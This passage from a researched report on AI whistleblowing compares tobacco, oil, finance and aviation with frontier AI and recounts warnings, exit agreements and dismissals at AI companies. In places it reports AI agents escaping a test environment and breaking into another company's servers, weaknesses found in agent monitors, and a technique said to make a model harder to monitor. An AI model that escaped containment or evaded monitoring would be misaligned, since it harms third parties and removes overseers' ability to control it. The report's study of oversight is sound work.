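Kessler's court also ordered the companies to publish corrective statements. The advertisements ran in 2017 and 2018, after years of appeals, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*. That was more than 60 years after the companies founded their research committee. The executives who hired Hill had almost certainly retired long before anyone faced a penalty for what they did. A penalty this late may punish a company, but it gives executives little reason to be cautious when the first results arrive.

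### Fossil fuels

Oil companies learned about global warming when it was still a forecast. In 1968 the Stanford Research Institute warned the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's largest US trade association, that rising carbon dioxide would raise temperatures and could melt the ice caps. By 1977 Exxon's scientists were warning the company's executives. In a 1979 internal study, Exxon staff wrote that, according to the most widely held theory, continued fossil fuel use would cause "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050".

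Most of these forecasts were accurate. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil’s global warming projections* (2023), searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers for every global temperature projection that the company's scientists had reported. They found 16, dating from 1977 to 2003, and compared them with the temperatures that followed. Between 63 and 83% of the projections were accurate. (Bommasani and colleagues misreport this as models that were 63 to 83% accurate.) The average projected warming was 0.20°C per decade, which matched the projections of academic and government scientists within the margin of error.

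The oil industry's public messages were very different from the warnings it received internally. In 1980 the American Petroleum Institute published a booklet that played down climate risks, six months after an engineer told its own task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". In 1997, before the United Nations climate negotiations in Kyoto, Mobil ran an advertisement in *The New York Times* arguing that the science was "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action".

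ExxonMobil denies that it suppressed climate research and points to more than 50 peer-reviewed articles by its scientists. Supran and Oreskes accept that the company contributed to climate science, but their paper, *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (2017), examines whether it told different audiences the same thing. They read 187 documents and recorded whether each acknowledged or doubted that climate change is real and caused by humans. Among documents that took a position, 83% of the peer-reviewed papers and 80% of the internal documents acknowledged it. Only 12% of the "advertorials", paid advertisements in the style of opinion articles, did so, while 81% expressed doubt.

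The figure for internal documents depends on whether early doubts are counted against the company. Supran and Oreskes did not count them, because nearly all the documents date from before 1990, when doubt was often reasonable. If early doubts are counted, 11 of the 18 internal documents that took a position both acknowledged and doubted human-caused warming, and only three simply acknowledged it. Treating ExxonMobil as one company is also a problem. The advertorials from before 1999 were Mobil's, while Exxon's scientists wrote many of the internal memos, and the two companies had not yet merged. But Mobil had helped write a 1995 industry primer that rejected the arguments of climate contrarians, and after the merger the merged company's advertorials continued to contradict its own scientists' papers from the same years.

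Exxon's internal memos became public in 2015, when journalists found them. Lawsuits followed, whereas in tobacco they had forced most of the documents into the open. (Supran and Oreskes have both given expert input to some of the climate cases, so they are not disinterested, though anyone can check their coding against the documents.)

It is hard to say how much all this delayed government action. Academic and government scientists knew as much as Exxon did, so a whistleblower who had taken Exxon's memos to Washington in 1982 would have taught officials little about the climate. The memos would mainly have been evidence of what the company believed, making its later doubts less credible.

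Officials can also be slow to act when no company is misleading them. In 1976, when the internet was still a government project, researchers documented 339 computer-related crimes and suggested ways to improve security. In 1988 a graduate student's runaway program compromised 5 to 10% of machines on the internet within a day, and many of the weaknesses remained afterward. Some of the delay in acting on tobacco and climate change would probably have happened even without campaigns to create doubt.

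### Thirty whistleblowers

Williams's leak shows what one insider can achieve, but a single case gives little idea of what usually happens to whistleblowers. Beri and Baker took their 30 cases from lists compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a Washington organisation that works with whistleblowers. They used interviews, news reports and academic sources to fill in 58 fields about each case, typically spending between 90 minutes and three hours per case. They preferred to leave a field empty when the evidence was unclear, so many of their results are ranges, where the lower figure counts only the clear cases and the upper figure adds all the unclear ones.

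| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| At least partly moral motive | at least 87% |
| Grudge among the motives | at least 33% |
| Financial motive | 27% |
| Retaliation | 57–67% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Harm to career | 43–57% |
| Benefit to career | 17–30% |
| First report went outside the organisation | 50% |
| Last report went outside the organisation | at least 83% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

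Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone inside the organisation, but most of these eventually went outside it. Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2019) had earlier found that whistleblowers also turned to more independent recipients over time. This suggests that a company has some control over whether a regulator hears from its staff, because many staff report internally first, and the company can then fix the problem or silence the person who raised it.

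The bias towards famous, successful cases distorts some figures more than others. The share who sought anonymity is probably too low, since a named person makes a better news story. The share whose last report went outside their organisation is probably too high, because an engineer whose manager fixes the fault doesn't end up on a list of notable whistleblowers. The career figures could be wrong in either direction, because fame can bring speaking fees and book contracts but may also make other employers wary.

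The high share of moral motives has some outside support. Kesselheim and colleagues (2010), as summarised by Beri and Baker, studied 26 people who had reported fraud by pharmaceutical companies. All 26 had filed lawsuits under the False Claims Act, a US law that entitles successful whistleblowers to 15 to 25% of the money the government recovers, yet they gave integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives. People who stand to gain money have a reason to play it down, so they may have overstated these motives. Whistleblowing was also stressful, and 13 of the 26 reported related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia.

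The 30 cases are a poor guide to AI because the whistleblowers were reporting wrongdoing that had already begun, most often fraud or a safety violation. At least 90% of them knew its general nature and scope, and in 80% of cases it was still going on. Pellman's engineer, by contrast, doesn't know whether anyone will ever use the model to attack a real water plant, and her employer may not have done anything wrong yet.

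### Paying people to report

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of what the authorities collect in cases that result from their information. To qualify, a whistleblower must voluntarily provide original information that leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million. The money comes from a fund financed by the violators, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

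If a tip leads the SEC to collect $10 million from a company, the whistleblower receives between $1 million and $3 million, or 10% to 30%. Since December 2020, the SEC has presumed that the whistleblower should get the full 30% if that comes to $5 million or less and they have done nothing that counts against them, such as taking part in the fraud or delaying the report without good reason. Whistleblowers do not have to report inside the company first, but doing so can raise the percentage. They receive no award if the SEC collects no money, as happened in 2025 to someone who had helped investigators understand complicated transactions and identify key witnesses.

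By January 2022 the programme had led to nearly $5 billion in sanctions, according to Better Markets (2022), an advocacy group. More than $3.1 billion of this was illegal profit and interest that violators had to give up, and over $1.3 billion had been returned to investors or was due to be. The National Law Review reported that by late 2024 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. Since an award cannot exceed 30% of the money collected, the authorities must have collected, or expected to collect, at least $7 billion in those cases. Some of these frauds would have come to light without a tip, so not all of the money is due to the programme.

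Most people who send a tip get no reward. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, of which two people sent roughly 12,000, and it rewarded 48 people. Total rewards also vary widely by year, from $255 million in fiscal 2024 to a little over $60 million in 2025. They more than doubled in 2026, according to Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*. But in the same year the agency's enforcement actions fell to 348 and the money it obtained fell to about $1.1 billion, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). Smaller sanctions now mean smaller rewards later, so someone deciding whether to report has to guess how strict the agency will be in several years.

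Beri and Baker recommend a similar programme for AI. Money rarely seems to have been decisive in their 30 cases, but only four of the whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them. Experiments generally find that rewards make people more likely to report, though the evidence is mixed on whether payment weakens moral motives. Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers more than 30% of the sanction, unless it is very large, because some would be giving up extremely high salaries. They cite a claim by OpenAI's chief executive that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A 30% reward would match one such bonus only if the sanction exceeded $330 million.

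A larger problem is that the reward is a percentage of a penalty. If Pellman's engineer reports a dangerous model that the company may legally release, there is no penalty and she receives nothing. She would have a claim if Pellman had broken an AI safety law or misled its investors about the test. The SEC's approach therefore suits reports of violations of existing rules, but does much less to encourage early warnings about dangers that lawmakers have not yet considered. Lawmakers have proposed separate protections for AI staff partly for this reason.

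### Near misses in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA had NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, collect the reports instead. NASA's staff remove names and other identifying details before sharing what they learn. The programme, now called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, has received more than two million reports.

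Pilots have a selfish reason to report their mistakes to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of an unintentional violation from another source, a pilot who reported the violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension.

Airlines have little reason to object to such reports. A report about a confusing chart does the airline almost no harm and reveals no commercial secret, whereas a crash frightens passengers away from the airline's competitors too. The loss is shared, as in Ding's model, but no rival speeds up when it hears the warning.

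The same industry has a worse record when a warning threatens sales of a new aircraft. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about flight-control software on the 737 MAX. The software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people, and pilots' reports of their own mistakes could not make up for the information Boeing withheld. A full account might have led the FAA to require more expensive pilot training, which would have made the aircraft less attractive to airlines.

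A frontier developer about to release a model is in a position more like Boeing's than a pilot's. An AI version of the NASA system would probably work best for small failures that many companies share, such as an agent deleting the wrong files. Immunity from the regulator's penalties would also do little to help Pellman's engineer, who has broken no rule and mainly needs protection from her employer.

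### How far AI resembles these industries

Frontier AI developers sell the products whose dangers they study, as tobacco and oil companies did, and they can influence outside opinion by funding research. But many developers have called for transparency, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, and many have published safety frameworks that specify which test results would trigger extra precautions. The tobacco industry's voluntary agreements are a reason to check whether AI developers follow these frameworks, but not evidence that they won't.

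Secrecy could matter more in AI than it did in tobacco or oil. Epidemiologists could count deaths among smokers without help from Philip Morris, and university scientists could build climate models as good as Exxon's. Outsiders cannot test an AI model that its developer has not released. Officials would therefore learn more from an AI insider than they would have from one at Exxon.

The evidence for AI risks is usually weaker than it was for smoking or climate change. By 1954 researchers could measure how much more often smokers died, but no one can measure deaths from an AI-designed pathogen that does not exist. Climate change is a closer comparison, because Exxon's staff wrote in 1982 that there was no unambiguous evidence of warming yet. But they could estimate that doubling carbon dioxide would raise temperatures by 1.3 to 3.1°C, and leading research institutions gave a similar range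 of 1.5 to 4.5°C. Forecasts of AI catastrophes rest on much less settled science, so a developer that stresses uncertainty may be right.

Supran and Oreskes's method can help tell honest uncertainty from manufactured doubt. They compared a company's internal statements with its public ones, which can be done without knowing the true size of the risk. Applying this method to AI would require internal documents, and the older cases suggest that these may take decades to appear, while developers now replace their leading models within months.

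AI companies also announce some dangers themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI stated that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. A test result that alarms a regulator may impress an AI company's investors, because it shows how capable the model is. A cigarette maker could not have attracted customers by announcing that its product was deadlier than expected. The comparison with tobacco is therefore strongest for findings that embarrass a company without showing that its model is capable, such as a safeguard that fails or a test that nobody ran.

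## Cases of AI company staff who warned

Some months before July 2026, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the account of the warnings to a letter that 20 House Democrats sent to OpenAI in October, which cited *The New York Times*.

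If the account is right, the warning reached people who could have acted on it, but they didn't because of a launch schedule. OpenAI later replayed the incident with new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. The two employees had probably found a real gap, then, though an attack is easier to catch in a replay than the first time. On August 31, OpenAI had answered an earlier letter from one of the lawmakers without mentioning the warnings.

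Few cases are this direct. More often, the company gives another reason for its actions, or the person who might have warned has signed a contract that forbids it.

### Shares in exchange for silence

For years OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an exit agreement with two kinds of restriction. A non-disclosure agreement forbids sharing a company's confidential information, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticising the company even without revealing secrets. OpenAI's restrictions were permanent, and they also ruled out anything that might damage its finances or reputation, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. (AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, is a non-profit that supports insiders. It is on their side, but it works from published sources.)

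OpenAI staff who refused to sign agreements to stay silent risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. This arrangement seems to have been in place since 2017. It let OpenAI secure their silence with equity it already owed them, and staff had more to lose by speaking as the company's value rose.

The agreement also forbade the former OpenAI staff who signed it to mention that it existed. In Grossman's apple example, buyers distrust an unlabelled box because they know the seller could have labelled it. Officials who heard no criticism from former OpenAI staff had no such reason to distrust the silence, because they could not tell whether the staff were content or had been paid to keep quiet.

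Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked for two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, resigned in April 2024. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement because he wanted to remain free to criticise the company, although he wasn't sure yet what he would say. On May 11 he wrote in an online comment that the equity he stood to lose was about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets put it at $1.7 to $2 million, so the family would have had roughly $300,000 to $350,000 left without it. The confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining still prevented him from describing everything he had seen.

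On May 17 the journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreements in Vox. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours, and the next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreement and to release former staff from it, except where the clause bound both sides. Altman apologised and said he had not known that the agreements let OpenAI take equity back. Vox reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had known about these provisions and signed off on them.

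Commercial incentives helped to create clauses like OpenAI's, and helped to end them once they were publicized. OpenAI probably gave way quickly because its clause was worth much less once people knew about it. Every former employee's silence looked suspicious, and recruits had a reason to prefer another employer. Anthropic, which competes for the same researchers, had similar terms in its standard severance agreements. One of its co-founders wrote in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since June 1 and would not enforce those already signed.

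OpenAI says that it never cancelled any vested equity. This may well be true, but the threat could have kept people silent without being carried out. More than 500 people may have signed the agreements, according to a post on the forum LessWrong, and AIWI knows of only five who have said that OpenAI released them from the agreements. It is unknown how many signers had a danger to report, and some, such as former sales staff, may never have thought about the agreement again.

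### The Right to Warn letter

On June 4, 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the Right to Warn letter. They argued that without effective government oversight, staff were among the few people who could hold the companies accountable. But they wrote, in a passage quoted by The Hill, that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns, except to the very companies" that might be failing to address them. They also objected that whistleblower laws did not protect people who report dangers that break no law.

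In the 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", current and former AI company staff asked developers to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, let staff report risks anonymously, and support open criticism. Their most contentious request was that companies not retaliate against staff who share confidential information about risks. A developer can allow criticism without revealing anything useful to competitors, but disclosing confidential test results might help them.

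Six of the 13 signers were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, even though the company had dropped its non-disparagement clause less than two weeks earlier or was about to drop it. These four still had salaries, unvested shares and managers at the company. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only signer working at either company who gave his name, and he still leads a research team there.

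OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, that it agreed debate was important, and that it already had an anonymous hotline. Google did not respond to requests for comment. Daniel Ziegler, a former OpenAI engineer who had signed, told CNN that it was hard for outsiders to judge how seriously the company took its safety commitments, given the commercial pressure to move quickly.

By July 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers had taken the dispute to a regulator, filing a complaint with the SEC that alleged OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting to the agency. Senator Chuck Grassley, whose office had received a copy of their letter to the SEC's chair, said the agreements seemed to chill both the right to speak up and the right to "receive due compensation" for it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure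 agreements with employees*.

The complaint brought AI risk to an agency with enforcement power, but only as a question about contracts. The SEC can penalise a company for gagging whistleblowers, but assessing whether the company's models are dangerous is outside its usual work. The agency has not disclosed whether it took any action. Five senators also wrote to Altman that month to ask whether OpenAI had removed the penalties for staff who raise concerns. *The Washington Post*'s report on the complaint made the issue harder for the company to ignore.

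In the same year, OpenAI published its internal policy for raising concerns, which prohibits retaliation and confirms that staff may report to government agencies. As far as outsiders know, OpenAI no longer threatens in its exit agreements to take away equity that staff have earned. But it can still dismiss people, and two disputes in 2026 show how hard it is for outsiders to judge its reasons.

### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

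Ryan Beiermeister, an OpenAI vice president who worked on safety, opposed a plan to allow adult content in ChatGPT and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI fired her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. According to people familiar with the matter cited by The Currency, the company told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". Landymore reports that OpenAI said her departure "was not related to any issue she raised".

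Her objection could have cost OpenAI money by delaying or stopping a product. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, stress that OpenAI fired her within weeks of it. The timing suggests retaliation but is weak evidence of it. A colleague can make a genuine complaint about someone who has also raised a genuine safety objection, though an employer that wanted to remove a critic would look for an unrelated ground like this one. To judge between these explanations, outsiders would need to see the complaint, the investigation and how OpenAI had treated similar complaints against people who raised no objections, none of which is public.

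Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger legal protection, argue that everyone still at the company takes a message from the impossibility of proving retaliation. This seems right even if OpenAI told the truth. Beiermeister's former colleagues cannot see the file either, so a cautious one might object less the next time.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

*The Wall Street Journal* reported on October 1, 2026 that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the external evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

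OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not say what the misconduct was. On October 9, it added in a statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

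The day before, Korbak, Wang and Balesni had published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. The letter and their social media posts describe more specifically what happened to each of them. All the reasons in this table are what the researchers say OpenAI told them.

| Researcher | Relevant work | Reason reported by the researcher | Researcher's reply |
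|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Contact with METR | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still changing |
| Balesni | Agreements between companies on keeping AI reasoning readable | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed |
| Wang | Arguments and evidence for the safety of models | Accessing an executive's email | The access was left over from recruiting; she opened one email by accident and reported it within minutes |

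Balesni's reported reason comes from *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by Koch and two other advocates for AI whistleblowers. They point out that on September 12 Altman called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators a great idea. On September 29, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that committed companies to working with an outside auditor or evaluator, and the dismissals came two days later.

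A company can welcome an evaluator and still insist on deciding what the evaluator sees. OpenAI also kept working with METR in some form. On October 22, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new ones. The dismissed researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. That did not happen immediately, although the exercise may have started before the dismissals.

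Later reports gave OpenAI's side more support. The company reportedly checked the three researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research. Disappearing messages prevent an employer from checking what its staff told an outsider, but they are also an ordinary precaution among people who work on security, and using them doesn't prove anything about what the messages contained. The researchers say they never gave confidential OpenAI information to anyone outside the company.

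The same fact can be both a trade secret and a safety warning. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information in the investigation concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. *The Information*, a technology news site, had published an article on September 1 about a secret technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that supposedly made the model harder to monitor. A competitor would like to know how such a technique works, while a regulator would like to know that it exists, because developers rely on reading a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour. The three researchers deny being the source and say the article undermined their work on limits that all companies would accept.

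In Ding's model, companies face the same problem, because a warning to defenders also informs a rival. An employee who discusses a hazard with an external evaluator creates this risk without the chief executive's consent. OpenAI would therefore have a commercial reason to punish loose handling of information even if it did not want to hide dangers, and its motives may have been mixed.

Whether the researchers broke a rule is also uncertain, because the rules may have been unclear. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was developing its policies for the investigation "in real time", and that conduct that was normal one month was grounds for dismissal the next. If so, both sides may be right, because the researchers could have broken a rule that OpenAI had not yet made clear. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the policies that applied in August and September, with secrets removed.

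"Whistleblower" is a poor fit for what is known so far. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the think tank LawAI, wrote on social media that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety organisations, and that there probably shouldn't be one. He withheld judgement on whether OpenAI had acted rightly. The 20 House Democrats were less cautious and called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers". They asked OpenAI to say by November 13 what the researchers had shared, with whom, and whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns.

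The effect on other staff is the same whatever the answers. Korbak and colleagues say their former coworkers are now afraid to speak. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the effect is plausible. An employee who does not know why three colleagues lost their jobs has to guess which conversations are safe, and the easiest precaution is to have fewer conversations. External evaluators would then learn less, even if OpenAI gave them the same formal access as before.

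### Leaving in order to speak

Some staff avoid the risk of dismissal by resigning first. William Saunders left OpenAI in February 2024. In September that year he told a Senate hearing that companies were racing ahead without knowing how to make advanced AI safe. In early 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, published a resignation letter saying that "the world is in peril", ABC15 reported. Sharma added that it was difficult to ensure that an organisation's principles really guided its actions.

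According to *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, 2026), Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk rose sharply afterwards. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026).

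Robinson's case is especially relevant because safety reports are one of the main sources officials use to learn about a model, and someone who has written them knows what they included and left out. But calling a culture broken is a judgement, so it gives officials a reason to ask questions but no test result to ask about.

This limit is common to people who leave. They can criticise more freely, but they usually stay bound by confidentiality, as Kokotajlo did, and they stop seeing new evidence. Saunders testified about seven months after he left. Someone in his position will soon be describing systems that the company no longer considers its best.

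In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 8, 2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called on safety-minded staff to quit. Two years earlier, he had endorsed the Right to Warn letter, which aimed to make it safer to criticise a company from inside. Also on October 8, Korbak et al. gave nearly the opposite advice, urging their former colleagues to keep holding OpenAI to its mission.

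The disagreement over whether safety staff should leave depends partly on how much influence they have. If executives overrule them whenever a launch is at stake, as reportedly happened before the Hugging Face incident, their presence may mainly reassure customers and officials. Leaving would remove that reassurance and slow the company a little. If executives listen even some of the time, a mass departure would mean fewer warnings are raised, because the company would lose the people most likely to notice a danger and report it.

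Companies can also cut the number of people looking for dangers without firing any of them. In February 2026 OpenAI dissolved a seven-person team created in 2024 to keep its development of advanced AI consistent with its mission. According to Tech Brew (2026), the team's leader said its research was "wrapping up". This may have been an ordinary reorganisation, and outsiders cannot know what the team would have found.

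Leaving harms AI researchers less than it harmed many of the whistleblowers from other industries whom Beri and Baker studied. Of the seven named signers of the Right to Warn letter, Saunders and Ziegler now work at Anthropic, Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton run research organisations, and Nanda kept his job. Researchers in such demand can find other work, which may be why the threat to their equity mattered more than the threat to their careers. An operations manager or a contractor who labels data would have fewer job offers.

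### Warning and staying

Many AI company staff warn openly and keep their jobs. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate that the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade was above 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk. In most industries, a senior employee who publicly said this about the product would not expect to stay for long, but Hubinger's warning is much closer to what Anthropic itself says.

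The largest open warning came on July 28, 2026, when 1,134 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They said each company and country faced too much competitive pressure to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support international work on the technical methods and forms of governance needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research.

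Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the staff asked for the ability to slow AI development later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. One tool for this might be a way for rival countries to verify that nobody was secretly continuing a training run. Without such verification, any agreement to slow down would reward cheating.

The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, OpenAI's chief scientist and Meta's chief AI scientist. A copy of the first day's list, saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 867 named and 267 anonymous signers. About 24% signed anonymously, compared with almost half of those who signed the Right to Warn letter. The programmer Simon Willison cites a later count of 1,324 signers. Korbak and colleagues put the number from OpenAI at 394 and credit Wang with coining "pacing" in this sense.

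Some signers wrote in strong terms under their own names. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and said no single participant was willing to stop. Two years earlier, every current OpenAI employee who signed the Right to Warn letter had remained anonymous.

The companies' attitude probably explains much of the difference. Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the new letter. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's endorsement, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

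A company gives up little by endorsing such a request, because any slowdown would apply to its rivals as well. The letter's statement that developers may soon automate AI research could also impress investors, so people who see warnings as marketing can fairly cite it. But many of the signers presumably own shares that could lose value if development slowed, which is some evidence that they were sincere.

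The signers got attention and their employers' support, but much less from the government they had addressed. The White House accord of September 29 relied on company promises that President Trump called "morally binding". Its commitment to outside evaluation could eventually make pacing easier to verify, but the accord was no substitute for an international effort to build verification tools, which would be a much larger undertaking.

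The people who stayed mostly gave general warnings about the industry, while the October dismissals concerned information about one company's systems. This suggests that employers more readily tolerate warnings that contain nothing a competitor, customer or regulator could use against them. That would be a problem for officials, who need to know which model failed which test. The evidence is thin, however, because Nanda kept his job after signing a letter that criticised his industry's secrecy, and there is no report that OpenAI punished the two employees who complained about its monitoring.

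### Twenty-two cases and a survey

AIWI has published a wider collection, chosen from more than 70 cases. It covers six named people and 16 reports that insiders gave anonymously to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. Of the six, only Kokotajlo's case is mainly about the risks of frontier AI. The other five people include Frances Haugen, who disclosed Facebook's internal research on the harm its products caused, and Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla.

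All six tried to raise their concerns inside their company before going outside it. Three later founded organisations, and one still works for the company they criticised. Krupski won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but remains unemployed. AIWI reports that the company changed something in every named case. But the collection favours successful cases, as Beri and Baker's does, so warnings in general probably lead to change less often. AIWI acknowledges that it cannot establish how far Kokotajlo's case influenced later laws.

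The anonymous cases contain more detail that officials could use. In April 2025, for example, insiders said that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days and had run some tests on earlier versions than the ones it released. They recalled that evaluators of a previous model had found some dangerous capabilities only two months into testing.

Anonymity gives only partial protection. According to a report from February 2026, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages, emails and documents, and used it to compare news stories based on leaks with internal records. The tool could then identify which staff had seen the leaked information. Companies may investigate leaks of trade secrets, but this tool works just as well for identifying someone who has told a journalist about a skipped safety test.

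OpenAI accounts for six of the 16 anonymous cases and xAI for five. These figures do not show that they are the worst employers, because OpenAI attracts more journalists than most of its competitors, and a company whose staff are too frightened to talk to anyone would not appear in the collection. AIWI also did not ask the companies to confirm the accounts.

Cases like these are good evidence of how a warning can fail. A single exit agreement is enough to establish that a company can use pay its staff have already earned to buy their silence. However many cases become well known, they can't establish how common silence is. If Kokotajlo had signed, the public might still not know about the 500 or so people who apparently did.

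A count of people dismissed after giving a warning does not show how many were dismissed because of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people at a developer raise safety concerns in a year and that the company dismisses 3% of all staff for unrelated reasons. Six people would lose their jobs after giving a warning even if the company never retaliated. To detect retaliation, someone would have to compare the dismissal rate among those who warned with the rate among similar staff who did not. The company has both rates, but a journalist who hears from the six people does not.

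A survey could reach some of the people who kept quiet, as Miceli and Near's questionnaires did in the 1980s. AIWI has designed one with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI asks them what concerns they could raise, what stops them and how their employers handle the concerns they do raise. AIWI plans to publish a report but had not released results on the survey's page as of June 2026.

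The survey lets people skip any question, including the name of their employer, and does not record their IP addresses. This should encourage frightened staff to answer, but it also makes it harder to confirm that they work where they say they do. AIWI plans to check by recruiting through known contacts and asking about small details that only insiders would know. Even if every answer is honest, the results may be skewed by who chooses to take part, because staff with a grievance may be keener to respond and those who most fear their employer may not open the link.

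## Channels in company policy and law

An engineer at Pellman, the hypothetical developer, now believes that an unreleased model could break out of its test environment. The model has not harmed anyone, and as far as she knows, the company has not broken any law. Whom she can safely tell depends on where she works, what her job is and what her employer has chosen to put in writing. Ideally her warning would be a protected disclosure, which is a report that the law forbids an employer to punish someone for making.

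### Reporting inside the company

Suppose Pellman has copied OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). Anyone who works for the company, including interns and contractors, may raise an "AI safety concern", meaning any good-faith concern that a model could harm customers, other people or society. The engineer doesn't have to show that anyone broke a rule. She can tell her manager, the Compliance team or an anonymous hotline that Compliance runs.

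Compliance would then ask internal or outside experts whether the right people had made the decision with enough information. If not, it could take the matter to senior leaders or the board's safety committee. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation. It does investigate reports of misconduct such as fraud or harassment, which it acknowledges within two business days and normally follows with an update within 30 days. Staff who raise a safety concern are promised only that Compliance will tell them when its review ends. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) praises the new deadlines without mentioning that they are in the policy's section on misconduct.

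OpenAI's policy also allows staff to go to a government authority, including Congress, without telling the company first. It does not give them the same freedom to go to journalists or outside safety organisations. The policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct, and OpenAI accused three safety researchers of a similar offence when it dismissed them in October 2026.

The engineer might not be able to enforce any of these promises. US technology companies generally employ people "at will", so they can dismiss someone without giving a reason. AIWI found no right of appeal in OpenAI's policy, and no language that makes its ban on retaliation binding beyond what the law already requires. But AIWI considered the policy the most comprehensive at any frontier developer, and judged that OpenAI had at least partly followed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations.

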